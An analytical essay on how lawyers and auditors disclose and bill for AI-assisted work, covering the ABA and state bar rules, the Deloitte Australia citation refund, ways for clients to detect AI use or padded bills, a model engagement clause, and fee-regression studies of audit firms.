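Disclosure is most useful before the parties agree on a price, while the client can still bargain or ask another lawyer for a quote. A lawyer may not know at the start exactly how she will use AI, but she can describe what she expects to do and tell the client if the plan changes substantially.

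The client should be able to reopen the agreed price only if the lawyer did not disclose her AI use on time. If the client could claim even half of the saving after an honest disclosure, the lawyer would lose more by reporting her AI use than she gained from it, so she would do better to work by hand or say nothing.

The client also has to check less if disclosing AI use costs the lawyer less money. Suppose disclosure costs her $1,200 and the client inspects one job in ten. Even if inspections always detect undisclosed AI use, she must stand to lose more than $12,000 when caught for disclosure to be the better choice. If the fee already assumes AI use and disclosure costs her only $50 of her time, a loss of more than $500 is enough.

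### Rules that already exist

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 requires lawyers to disclose their use of AI in some cases but not all. A lawyer must answer truthfully if the client asks, and must disclose AI use if the engagement terms require it. She must also consult the client when AI output will influence a significant decision in the case, or when AI use bears on the basis or reasonableness of her fee. The fee condition probably covers a lawyer who quotes $4,000 for a review she expects to finish in four hours using AI. Before entering a client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a standard paragraph in an engagement letter is not enough. In other situations, whether she must disclose AI use depends on the facts.

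States were divided when the ABA issued the opinion. According to JD Supra's *Must a Lawyer Disclose Generative AI*, some did not require consent as long as lawyers kept client information confidential, while others told lawyers to consider disclosure more generally.

California's state bar has since tried to make an effect on fees a trigger for disclosure, but dropped that trigger. ABA Journal's *California Bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules* describes a proposed comment that would have required lawyers to tell clients about technology that posed a significant risk or materially affected the "scope, cost, manner or decision-making process" of the representation. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) notes that lawyers would not have had to disclose every use, but would have had to reassess the need for disclosure as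 the case developed.

After public comments, the State Bar of California replaced its earlier draft with one that requires lawyers to keep evaluating what the client needs to know. The factors in its *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include the novelty of the technology, its risks and benefits, and the client's sophistication, but not cost. The comment period on that version closed in August 2026.

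Separate guidance that the bar's trustees approved in May does address cost. Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers must consider telling clients how they intend to use AI, and fee agreements should state how far AI figures in the lawyer's rates. Clients can then use this information before the price is final. A new state law on lawyers' use of AI takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its duties, as listed in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026), cover confidentiality, checking output and verifying citations, but not telling clients about AI use.

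Other states have chosen different triggers. Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing* reports that Alabama's bar links disclosure to billing, advising lawyers to be open about AI so that they do not inflate their bills. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, include a guideline on disclosure and consent, as well as a glossary entry for "material use."

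Florida's latest proposal recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program or when an AI agent is recording their conversations with a lawyer (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). Those recommendations would not apply to a lawyer who uses AI alone at her desk. A final vote is likely in spring 2027.

**Corporate clients** can set stricter terms through outside-counsel guidelines, the standing instructions a company gives its law firms. Because lawyers have to follow these guidelines, they are the easiest place to list tasks and approved tools. Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* advises firms to consider raising AI in the guidelines, in engagement terms and in the instructions for individual matters. But a firm with two hundred corporate clients may have to follow two hundred definitions,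 and its associates could misread them the way freelancers did.

One-time clients have no guidelines of their own and depend on the lawyer's paperwork. According to its guide to AI, the Illinois ARDC, which disciplines lawyers in the state, publishes a sample notice that firms can adapt for engagement papers or their websites.

Government clients in Australia can use model clauses for suppliers. According to Mallesons' *The DTA’s model AI clauses*, the supplier must keep AI records and ensure that neither it nor its subcontractors use banned systems. The record-keeping duty lasts only while the supplier is using AI on the contract, so Mallesons suggests that agencies consider extending it. An extension is important because errors often come to light after the work ends. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports that the government also plans clauses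 that require openness about generative AI and hold consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they used it.

The EU AI Act hardly applies to private professional advice. Article 50 requires companies that supply chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, so it can cover a law firm's automated intake assistant. Suppliers of AI that generates text must also mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated, but this does not require a lawyer to tell her client that she used AI.

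Article 50 also requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This does not cover a contract review for one client, but it might cover a consultant's published report on a welfare system. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, and most consulting firms would claim to meet both conditions.

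### Deloitte Australia's late disclosure

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalizes jobseekers. The report came out on July 4, 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*, and in August it emerged that some of its references did not exist.

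A welfare academic had noticed the errors and contacted a journalist. In emails that DEWR later released, a deputy secretary called the allegations serious and asked Deloitte to respond by the end of the day. The journalist sent a further list of citation errors on August 27.

Deloitte first acknowledged using AI in the methodology section of a corrected report dated September 26. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o and ran on DEWR's cloud account, so DEWR may already have held some evidence of its use. The web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described the changes only as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes." DEWR replaced the report again in February 2026 after finding more to correct.

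CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value. The department said the recommendations still stood. Christopher Rudge, the academic who found the errors, disagreed because of what he called a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology," according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025).

In November, the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte* (2025) reported that Deloitte had wrongly told another department that it had informed DEWR about the AI, and had to correct the statement. By December, the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

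A refund of that size would do little to deter consultants from hiding their use of AI. A consultant who expected disclosure to reduce the fee by 30% would lose less by hiding the AI and later refunding 22%, even if discovery were certain. Losing access to government contracts would be far more serious. But the refund followed false references, so the case doesn't show what a client would demand for undisclosed AI in an accurate report. Early disclosure would have given the department a good reason to check the references before publication, though it would not have removed the false ones by itself.

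### Ways to check

**Reading the work** takes little effort but is a poor way to detect AI. The consulting managers Yang and colleagues tested could not tell AI-assisted briefs from unassisted ones. Judging by their guesses, if half of all briefs involved AI, a manager who suspected AI in a brief would be right only 52% of the time. Detection software can also wrongly flag work done without AI, and a client who pastes a confidential contract into an outside detector may expose it.

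A client who reads the work is more likely to notice AI use if nobody checked the output. Cheong and colleagues cite a tracker that had recorded 1,345 court incidents of fabricated citations by April 2026, involving 509 attorneys. Looking for false references won't reveal AI use by a lawyer who checked the output properly, because none will remain.

In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) studied a World Bank research assistant that links its statements to pages in official reports. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries used it over five months, and the links helped them decide how far to trust its answers. If a lawyer gave the page and clause behind each warning in a contract review, the client's in-house lawyer could check a few of them in minutes. This would show whether those warnings were right, but not who or what wrote the review.

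A tool log can show that someone ran an AI tool on a particular document at a particular time. It does not show how long the lawyer spent reading the output, so a client cannot use it to tell four hours of careful review from ten padded hours. It also misses AI tools used on personal phones, and many workers use AI without their employer's knowledge. If the firm keeps the log, the client has to trust the firm not to leave anything out.

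Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle with logs than with any other check, because prompts can reveal legal strategy or another client's business. Under Florida's proposed opinion, as Robert describes it, lawyers would warn clients that the clients' own prompts and chat histories on outside services may not be protected by attorney-client privilege, which lets clients keep legal advice from an opponent. A safer log lists the tool, date, task and client but leaves out the prompts. The firm has to tag each use with the right client, which takes little work if its software does so automatically and a lot if lawyers have to do it from memory.

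A client who only compares the bill with an estimate of how long the job takes without AI would miss the most obvious padding. If a job takes ten hours without AI and four with it, a lawyer can use AI, bill ten hours and match the estimate exactly. The client also needs to know how long the job usually takes with AI. Even then, if the client questions every bill above six hours, a lawyer who charges $400 an hour can add $800 to a four-hour job without raising suspicion. The client would also question an honest fifteen-hour review of a contract with disorganized schedules.

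Collecting reliable estimates takes time and requires comparing bills from several firms, whose rates may be confidential. Law firms that shared prices with each other could break antitrust law, as the old bar fee schedules did. A large client can use the bills it receives, and smaller clients could rely on an independent company that publishes only averages.

**Reviewing invoices with AI.** Software can read thousands of billing entries and find duplicates, vague descriptions, suspicious rounding or a lawyer who billed 26 hours in one day. But it has only the invoice to check, and a carefully padded invoice looks like an accurate one for manual work. A lawyer can also use AI to write convincing descriptions of work she never did. To catch her billing two clients for the same hour, the software would need both clients' invoices, and neither client should have the other's.

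False alarms could use up much of the saving. Suppose 50 of 1,000 invoices contain padding, and the software flags 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones. It flags 40 padded invoices and 95 honest ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged invoices are padded. A client should treat a flag as a reason to ask for an explanation, not as proof. Billing entries can reveal legal strategy too, so the client has to be as careful about where this software sends data as the lawyer is with her own software.

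Competing fixed bids make AI use matter less to the client, although they don't reveal it. If one lawyer quotes $4,000 for a contract review and two others quote $2,000, the client has some evidence that $4,000 is high without inspecting anyone's software. The low bidders may plan to skip checking the AI's output, so the client still needs to have some of the work redone to check it. Preparing bids takes lawyers' time, which makes this impractical for very small jobs. The client also has to describe the contract to several firms, some of which may represent the other side, so it should remove names and prices first.

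### A model clause

The following clause is for a lawyer who does repeated contract reviews for the same client. The parties would choose the terms in brackets.

> 1. The lawyer may use [named tools] to compare the contract with the client's standard terms and to draft comments. The fee assumes this use.
> 2. She will tell the client in writing before she uses AI for any other drafting or advice, or puts the client's information into any other tool. She need not report spelling or grammar tools.
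> 3. If she bills by the hour, she will charge only for time that a person worked, and will explain why before she goes over [five] hours.
> 4. AI use that she reports on time does not change an agreed price. If she fails to report it, the client may recover up to [half] of the fee for that job.
> 5. She will record each tool, the date, the task and who checked the output, and keep the record for [two years]. A reviewer whom both sides accept may inspect the record for [one job in ten], but not her prompts or other clients' information.

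The table tests it on the solo lawyer with time to spare.

| Behavior | At $400 an hour | At a flat fee of $3,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Underuse | She has to explain a sixth hour, but can blame a difficult contract | Using AI leaves her $550 better off, so she has little reason to avoid it |
| Padding | Billing five hours for four gains her $400, and beyond that she needs a false explanation | She has no hours to pad |
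| Silent use | She has no reason to hide the listed tasks, but could hide others | The same |
| Open use | She earns $1,600 in fees, less than for manual work if the client accepts ten hours | She keeps the full $3,700 |

The disclosure clause works much better with a flat fee. Under hourly billing, it can discourage professionals from padding their hours, but they can still earn more by working slowly by hand than by using AI and billing honestly.

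Under either type of fee, the disclosure rule is weakest when the lawyer leaves AI use out of her own record. Suppose the flat-fee lawyer lets AI write the negotiating advice without telling the client, which frees an hour worth $100 to her. The client can recover $1,850 if the omission is found but inspects only one job in ten, so an inspection would have to uncover it more than 54% of the time to make hiding AI use unprofitable on average. An inspector who sees only her record is unlikely to do that well. If she would also lose a client worth $10,000, a success rate of just over 8% is enough. The threat of losing the client therefore deters her more than the threat of a refund. The parties may need local legal advice on the refund amount, because courts in many countries will not enforce a penalty out of proportion to the harm.

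For a $200 freelance job, where inspections make no sense, the client could put two sentences in the job posting: "You may use AI for research and first drafts, but please write the customer emails yourself. The price already allows for this, so tell me only if you want to use AI for anything else." A freelancer who reads that does not have to guess from the pay or the deadline whether AI is allowed, and she has no violation to hide if she uses it for research.

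## Who keeps the time saved in legal work

American law firms have adopted AI quickly, and on average they are earning more. Under hourly billing, a lawyer who uses AI and bills honestly loses income if she has no other work to fill the hours saved. But a firm's income also depends on its rates, its write-offs and how much new work comes in, so rising income doesn't show that lawyers padded their bills or avoided AI.

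### The forecast and a reply to it

Perlin uses the name "AI Efficiency Hypothesis" for the usual forecast that AI will shorten tasks, so lawyers will bill fewer hours, revenue will fall, and firms will replace hourly billing with something that pays better. A 1989 essay in an ABA publication had already suggested that technology might push firms toward charging by value, and a 1998 law review article made much the same case.

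Partners have reason to fear losing hours, because salaries stay the same when billed hours fall. In Perlin's example, an associate costs the firm $200,000 a year and brings in $400,000 in fees. The other $200,000 goes to the firm's remaining expenses and the partners' profit. If AI cut her billed hours by 10% and nothing else changed, her fees would fall by $40,000, leaving 20% less for those expenses and profit.

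Perlin replies that other things probably will change. He accepts that AI can be far cheaper on particular tasks, citing a New Zealand study in which it matched or beat junior lawyers at spotting issues in procurement contracts for 0.03% of the cost. But he doubts that total hours will fall much for many lawyers, and he thinks the other terms in his equation could make up for any drop.

Legal Futures' *GenAI could "reinforce rather than disrupt" the billable hour* summarizes how this could happen. Clients may accept higher rates from a lawyer who spends more of her time on valuable work. Firms could write off less if AI drafts bills that follow the client's guidelines and takes over the routine tasks that clients often refuse to pay for. Firms could also use software in place of some junior associates, or give juniors harder work sooner and charge more for them.

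### Hours, rates, write-offs and expenses so far

Lawyers report saving much less time over a whole week than the trials found on single tasks. 8am, which sells billing software to law firms, collected more than 1,300 responses from legal professionals, mostly in North America, in September and October 2025 for its *2026 Legal Industry Report* (2026). According to Above the Law (2026), 69% of respondents used generative AI, up from 31% a year earlier. Of the users, 38% said they saved one to five hours a week and 14% said they saved six to ten.

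Respondents saved about 1.6 hours a week on average, or 4% of a 40-hour week, assuming that savings fell in the middle of each range and that everyone else saved nothing. Above the Law calculates that a lawyer who lost six to ten hours a week at $300 an hour would give up $86,000 to $144,000 a year, but only one user in seven saved that much time.

Total hours have not fallen at larger firms. Thomson Reuters has financial data from 184 US firms, including 108 of the 200 top-grossing. At the average firm, billable hours worked grew by 1.9% in 2025 and the number of lawyers by 2.9%, so hours per lawyer fell by about 1%. AI could explain a drop of that size, but so could firms hiring in expectation of more work. Thomson Reuters attributes the growth in total hours largely to demand created by trade wars and changes in regulation.

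Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report*, published in October 2026, projects that lawyers will record 42% of an eight-hour day as billable in 2026, up from 39% in 2025. That adds about 14 minutes a day. AI could raise the share by taking over unbilled administrative work, or by recording billable minutes that lawyers used to forget. But the share had already risen from 28% in 2016 to 39% in 2025, and most of that rise can't be due to generative AI.

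Thomson Reuters found that the average firm's rates rose 7.3% in 2025, while inflation was around 3%. Rate increases accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in the value of the hours worked. But a 7.3% increase offsets only a 6.8% cut in hours. To earn the same from a contract review that takes four hours instead of ten, a firm would have to raise its rate from $600 to $1,500.

Firms aren't using AI to justify these increases either. Thomson Reuters reports that their leaders worry more about proving they are still worth their current rates. The software also costs too little to explain much of the increases. A law firm executive quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* (2026) estimated its cost at $50 to $350 a month for each lawyer, or at most $4,200 a year, while a 7.3% increase brings in about $83,000 a year from a lawyer who bills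 1,900 hours at $600 an hour.

Many clients avoided rate increases by moving work to cheaper firms. According to Thomson Reuters, they paid less per hour for the average legal service in 2025 than in 2024, even though the average firm charged more.

**Write-offs.** Small firms have raised their income mostly by billing more of the time they record. In 8am's *SMB Law Billing and Payments Report* (2026), monthly billings were 5% to 8% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, although hourly rates rose in only one of the four size groups. The data come from more than 60,000 firms that use 8am's products, most of them in the US (Ambrogi, 2026, *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds*).

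Firms with eleven or more employees recorded slightly fewer hours but billed nearly 12% more, because the share of recorded hours they billed rose from 44% to 49%. (These shares are far below the 85.6% realization for associates at larger firms, probably because recorded hours here include time that firms never meant to bill.) Perlin predicted this pattern, but tighter management or better billing software could produce it without any AI. The pattern also didn't hold for solo lawyers, who recorded almost 9% more hours and billed 69% of them, down from 70%.

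Clients rejected 18% of law firms' invoices in 2025, up from 11%, as more clients used AI to review bills, according to the billing software company Elite. Its data come from about 400 firms, including roughly half of the 200 largest in the US. Elite sells a product meant to prevent rejections, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The figure also doesn't measure lost revenue, because a firm can often correct a rejected invoice and still be paid.

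Expenses have risen, although Perlin predicted they would fall. Thomson Reuters found that firms spent 9.7% more on technology in 2025 and 8.2% more on lawyers' pay. Firms are hiring lawyers as well as buying the software. Profits still grew by 13% at the average firm because both rates and demand rose. If demand weakens, firms will still have the larger payroll.

### Whether clients have seen a saving

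Everlaw, which sells software for searching legal documents, has surveyed law firms' clients twice. The first survey, run with the Association of Corporate Counsel, a professional body for in-house lawyers, covered 657 in-house legal professionals in 30 countries. They responded in the summer of 2025, according to Law360's *In-House Teams Increasing GenAI Use, Relying Less On Firms*.

Everlaw's *Generative AI's Growing Strategic Value for Corporate Law Departments* (2025) found that 59% of respondents did not know whether any of their law firms were using generative AI on their organization's matters, while 37% said that some or all of their firms were and 3% said none were. When asked what savings they had seen from their firms' use of AI, 59% chose "no noticeable savings yet." Only 13% had seen fewer billable hours on tasks such as drafting, and 7% had seen a lower total cost than for similar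 past matters.

A client who doesn't know whether her firm uses AI can't say how much AI saved her. If a lawyer used AI without telling her and accurately billed four hours instead of ten, she might think the bill was smaller because the contract was easy.

Of the respondents who had seen no savings, 63% said it was too early, 58% said firms hadn't adjusted their prices, and 48% said AI still needed a lot of human checking (they could give more than one reason). If checking uses up the time that AI frees, there may be little to pass on. *AI Efficiency vs. the Billable Hour* (Dawson, 2026), written by 8am's general counsel, cites a survey by Foxit, a document-software company, which found that checking took up most or all of the time saved. The results of the randomized trials conflict with Foxit's, at least for law students, who finished most tasks faster with AI.

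The second survey gave a very different result. Everlaw and the polling company Wakefield Research surveyed 300 in-house professionals, and Pasternak (2026) reported their answers in *New Research* in October 2026. Only 8% had seen no savings from their law firms' use of AI, while 13% called the savings significant, 56% moderate and 23% slight.

The shares of clients without savings in the two surveys, 59% and then 8% a year later, are not directly comparable. Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026) covers only American respondents, and it asked how large the savings were, while the earlier survey asked what kind they were. Pasternak also attributes the savings reported by 92% of respondents partly to legal departments now doing more work themselves. A company that stops sending contracts to its law firm spends less on outside lawyers even if the firm doesn't charge less for its work.

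A 2025 study by Axiom, an on-demand legal services company, found in-house teams frustrated over how law firms bill for AI-assisted work and who benefits from the time saved, according to *Tensions Escalating Over AI Billing* (Knockless, 2025). Axiom competes with law firms, so it gains if companies believe that firms are keeping the savings.

Some of the saving may be reaching the clients of very small firms. Clio's *Why Working Faster Isn't Making Your Solo Practice More Profitable* (2026) reports that 71% of solo lawyers and 75% of small firms use AI, but only about a third have earned more from it. For most of them, Clio says, the time saved leads to shorter days and smaller invoices. Law360 Canada's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says* reports that Clio surveyed nearly 3,000 legal professionals, 1,202 of them its own customers.

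Honest hourly billing should produce the smaller invoices that Clio treats as a problem for the lawyer. According to the Law360 article on the same research, 86% of solo lawyers had not changed their pricing because of AI. A lawyer who keeps her old rate and works fewer hours on a job passes the saving on to the client without deciding to. However, Clio's description comes from an article promoting better business planning, and the increase in solo lawyers' recorded hours in 8am's data is hard to reconcile with shorter working days.

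### Clients push harder in 2026

Few clients asked for AI savings at first. In 8am's survey from the autumn of 2025, 83% of respondents said clients weren't citing AI to press for lower prices, and 75% said clients hadn't asked them to show that AI made them more efficient. In the Everlaw survey that summer, 80% of legal departments neither encouraged nor required their firms to use AI.

By September 2026, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup, some of the largest buyers of legal work, were pressing major firms to show how AI had reduced their bills, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026). Citi had begun asking firms that bid for its work to explain their savings from AI. Morgan Stanley was moving much of its outside legal work to competitive bidding and alternatives to hourly fees.

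Morgan Stanley's approach will probably work better than Citi's. A firm that answers Citi's question has to estimate how long the job would have taken without AI, and a high estimate makes it look better. A firm bidding against others for Morgan Stanley's work has to offer a low price, whatever it says about its software. Few clients can attract as many bidders as a large bank, though.

Law firms also face this pressure outside Wall Street. Amitabh Lal Das, general counsel of Hyundai Motor India, told a panel in New Delhi in August that he had sometimes paid more for a firm's research than for its advice. Thyagarajan (2026) reports in *Law firms should bill fewer hours when AI cuts time spent* that Das now wants firms to do that research with AI and not charge him for it. Das also said an associate could do some seven-hour tasks in ten minutes.

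Das is right to object to paying for seven hours if the work took ten minutes. But research still takes time to check, and lawyers may bill for checking. If he refuses to pay for any research, his firms have a reason to skip the checking or to record the time as advice.

Companies can also keep the saving by doing the work themselves. In Everlaw's 2026 survey, 54% of respondents who use law firms said they were already sending them less work because of AI, and another 44% expected to within a year. Yet Bloomberg Law's *Legal Teams Lean More on Outside Providers and AI, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that 47% of legal chiefs relied on outside providers to handle added work and risk, up from 32% a year earlier. Both can be true if departments keep routine contracts in-house while total legal work grows. The outside providers may also include companies that aren't law firms.

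Two senior officials at Norton Rose Fulbright, a large international firm, told Bloomberg Law in April that in hourly matters the firm bills only for hours actually worked, and that "if AI saves time, that savings passes to the client." They also said that lawyers should spend the time they recover on more valuable work for the same matter, or on other clients' matters.

These policies are compatible, but the second can cancel the effect of the first. Suppose AI cuts a $600-an-hour contract review from ten hours to four, and the lawyer spends the other six on negotiating strategy for the same contract. She works and bills ten hours, so the client still pays $6,000. The better preparation may be worth the money, but a client who would rather save the $3,600 should say so before the lawyer starts the extra work.

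### What the figures show about lawyers' behavior

Higher rates and added work explain most of the growth in revenue at larger firms, but it is much less clear how much of either is related to AI. Rates were outpacing inflation before generative AI arrived, although the gap has since widened, and tariffs would have brought in new work regardless of what software lawyers used. I would not read the 7.3% increase as a measure of how much of the gains from AI firms kept.

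Outright avoidance of AI now looks rare. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* found that 94% of 543 British legal professionals used it in mid-2026. But a lawyer counts as a user even if she only asks AI to shorten an email and then spends ten hours reviewing a contract by hand. Full adoption by firms is less common. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports that 28% of firms with 20 or more lawyers said they had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with at least 150 lawyers, the share was 56%. Many lawyers who use AI could therefore still be underusing it.

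Rapid adoption also does not disprove the claim that hourly billing gives lawyers a reason to hide or avoid AI, because 2025 was an unusually busy year. Lawyers who use AI and bill honestly lose little income when other clients are waiting to fill the time saved, but much more when work is short. Thomson Reuters forecast that hours would shrink slightly around the middle of 2026. A long slow period would test the claim better than a boom.

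Law firms commonly used AI without telling clients in 2025. Most in-house respondents didn't know whether their firms used AI, and only 3% said that none did. Clients seem better informed in 2026, but a client who knows that a firm uses AI may still not know whether it was used on a particular contract. These figures don't show whether the bills were accurate.

Padding is the hardest to judge. If a lawyer uses AI to finish a task in four hours but records the ten it used to take, the firm's total hours won't show the time saved. Steady total hours could therefore mean that lawyers are padding their hours, underusing AI, or filling the saved time with new work.

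### Padding before AI

Nobody has a good estimate of how common padding was before AI, so a recent increase would be hard to spot. Perlin quotes the law professor William Ross, who wrote in *The Honest Hour* (1996) that lawyers add unnecessary work to inflate bills and that this is almost impossible to prove. When Ross surveyed about 250 lawyers in 2007, more than half admitted that the prospect of billing extra time had influenced them to do pointless work.

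Those lawyers were describing pointless work they really did, not padding. They also chose whether to respond, so their answers can't establish a rate for the whole profession. Still, the survey suggests that the temptation to run up hours is much older than AI.

Unnecessary work also distorts comparisons with the past. If a contract review used to take ten hours, two of them unnecessary, and now takes four with AI, a client might credit AI with saving six hours when it saved only four.

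### Data that would separate the explanations

Firm-wide totals mix all these kinds of behavior, but records for individual matters from before and after a firm adopted AI could separate many of them. The table shows what to look for in similar jobs billed by the hour.

| Explanation | Hours worked per job | Hours billed per job | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underuse | Unchanged | Unchanged | Software logs show little AI use |
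| Checking uses up the saving | Unchanged | Unchanged | Logs show AI use, and time records show more checking |
| Added work on the same job | Unchanged | Unchanged | Time records show new tasks |
| Padding | Fall | Unchanged | Logs show AI use |
| Silent use with accurate bills | Fall | Fall | The client received no notice |
| Higher rates | Fall | Fall | Rates rise faster than at firms without AI |
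| More jobs | Fall | Fall | Each lawyer handles more matters |

Hours can change for reasons other than AI, so firms that adopt it need to be compared with firms that haven't. Suppose one firm adopts AI and its contract reviews drop from ten billed hours to seven, while similar reviews elsewhere drop from ten to nine. AI then accounts for about two of the three hours. Suppose the firm also raises its rate from $600 to $660 while the others stay at $600. Its client pays $4,620, which is $780 less than the $5,400 charged elsewhere. The two hours were worth $1,200 at the old rate, so the pass-through, the share of the saving that reaches the client as a lower fee, is 65%.

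That calculation assumes the time records are accurate. If the lawyer worked four hours but billed seven, AI saved five hours worth $3,000, and the pass-through was only 26%. Researchers would need evidence of the hours worked that doesn't come from the lawyer, such as records of when she opened and edited the documents. Those records would still leave out phone calls and time spent thinking.

A firm can also overestimate the time AI saves if it tries the software first on its easiest contracts, since those jobs would be quick anyway. It could avoid this by choosing at random which teams get the software first and comparing their work with that of the teams still waiting.

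Firms and clients rarely collect such evidence. LawFuel's *Law Firms Are Rolling Out AI Faster Than They Can Measure Changes* (2026) bases that conclusion on research into changes in lawyers' behavior by BARBRI, a legal training company. Among clients, Everlaw's *81% of CLOs Say GenAI Accelerates Legal Work* reports that few legal departments track advanced measures of results.

Software companies are better placed to start. Clio compares firms that use its AI with similar firms that don't, and finds 8.1% more revenue per lawyer at the firms that use it. The difference may arise because successful firms are more likely to buy the product. If Clio published the hours billed and the price of similar jobs before and after each firm began using its AI, clients could see whether any of the extra revenue came from them.

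## Who keeps the time saved in auditing

Auditing has some of the data that legal work lacks. In an audit, an outside accounting firm checks a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. The company and its auditor usually agree on the fee beforehand, and listed companies in many countries publish it. South Korean companies also publish how many hours the audit took. When AI shortens an audit, the accounting firm keeps the saving until the next fee negotiation, as a lawyer does under a flat fee.

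### How auditors set a fee

An audit firm bases its fee on how much work it expects to do. A large company has more to test, and one with several lines of business or foreign subsidiaries takes longer than a simple company of the same size. Risk also raises the fee, because a company in financial trouble needs more testing and its auditor is more likely to end up in court if the accounts prove wrong. The firm estimates how many hours each grade of staff will need, multiplies them by its rates and negotiates from there. A hypothetical audit that needs 2,000 hours at an average of $150 an hour would cost $300,000 before negotiation.

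Outside researchers seldom have access to those estimates, so they compare published fees across thousands of companies. Their method, the fee regression, goes back to a 1980 article by the accounting scholar Dan Simunic. It estimates how much a company's size, complexity and risk each add to the fee, and then whether clients of firms that invested in AI pay less than similar companies elsewhere. In words:

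log of later fee = constant + AI effect × auditor's AI investment + effect of current fee + effects of size, complexity and risk + industry and year effects + unexplained remainder

In symbols, for company i in year t and its fee n years later:

ln F(i, t+n) = a + b × A(i, t) + c × ln F(i, t) + d × X(i, t) + industry + year + e

F is the fee, A is the auditor's AI investment, X is the list of company characteristics, and b is the coefficient of interest. Because the equation uses logarithms, b = −0.02 means that the fee is about 2% lower for each one-unit increase in A. Including the current fee helps account for lasting features of a client that researchers can't observe. The year effects remove anything that changed every company's fee, such as inflation, so b can be negative even while all fees are rising.

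### Estimates from before generative AI

Audit firms don't publish how much they spend on AI for each audit, so Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, counted AI workers instead. They searched more than 310,000 resumes from the 36 largest US audit firms for terms such as "machine learning" and found that AI workers grew from 0.08% of staff in 2010 to 0.37% in 2019. They measured investment by the change in that share over three years. They report the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, about 0.07 percentage points, or seven more AI workers per 10,000 employees.

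After an increase of that size, audit fees were 0.9% lower the next year, 1.5% lower after two years and 2.1% lower after three, though the one-year estimate is only weakly significant. On the average fee of $2.63 million, the reduction grows from about $24,000 to $55,000. The number of accounting employees was 3.6% lower after three years and 7.1% lower after four, with the loss concentrated among junior staff. Clients were also five percentage points less likely to restate their accounts (correct them after publication), from an average of 14%.

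A drop of more than a third in restatements is a large effect to attribute to seven extra AI staff per 10,000 employees. Fedyk and colleagues argue that firms that hire AI staff also tend to buy more AI software, so the headcount reflects a much larger investment. Even so, the size of the effect suggests that these firms may have been improving in other ways too.

The total fees paid by clients in the sample rose from about $12.9 billion in 2010 to $18.1 billion in 2019, although the number of audits fell from 4,866 to 4,558. If the regression is right, fees would have risen slightly faster without AI.

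*How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) covers almost the same years but reaches different conclusions. It compares individual offices before and after each hired its first AI worker, using offices without AI workers as a control group.

| | Fedyk and colleagues | Law and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 36 US audit firms, 2010–2019 | 648 US offices of 163 firms, 2011–2019 |
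| AI measure | Growth in the firm's share of AI workers | Whether the office had hired an AI worker |
| Audit fees | 0.9% lower after one year, 2.1% after three | No significant change |
| Staff | 3.6% fewer after three years, 7.1% after four | 4.3% more auditor jobs |
| Restatements | 5 percentage points less likely | No significant change overall, but serious ones 1.2 points less likely |

Law and Shen also reran the earlier staff analysis and doubt its result. It held only when the equation included both firm size and membership of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Those two variables overlap heavily, which can make an estimate look more certain than it is. Law and Shen add that slower job growth does not necessarily mean fewer jobs.

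The two studies may differ on fees because they measured different things. Firms mostly develop AI tools centrally, so an office with no AI worker may use the same software as one with three, and comparing those offices would hide much of AI's effect. But partners Law and Shen interviewed said that local offices often decide whether to use the tools, and a local AI worker can help with that. Together, the two studies support at most a small cut in fees.

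Neither study shows who kept the saving. Law and Shen point out that fees could have stayed level because AI saved nothing overall or because firms kept what it saved, and their data can't separate the two. The 11 partners they interviewed said AI had not lowered fees, and attributed this to the cost of the technology, the continuing need to meet audit standards and higher pay. Partners share the profits, so they would have reason to say this whether or not firms had kept the saving. Almost all of the 17 partners interviewed for the earlier study said clients expected fees to drop.

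### Why AI's effect is hard to isolate

Firms that invest in AI also differ from other firms in other ways. AI workers averaged 0.34% of Deloitte's staff and 0.01% of BDO's, but the two firms also differ in size, reputation and the kind of client they attract. A firm losing clients over price might hire AI specialists because it already plans to charge less. A fee cut that the firm would have made anyway would then appear in the regression as an effect of AI.

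The one-year fee estimate also rests on far fewer independent comparisons than its 19,299 audits, because all clients of one firm in a given year share the same AI figure. The useful comparison is between 36 firms. Fedyk and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if each audit were an independent comparison, so the margins are probably too narrow.

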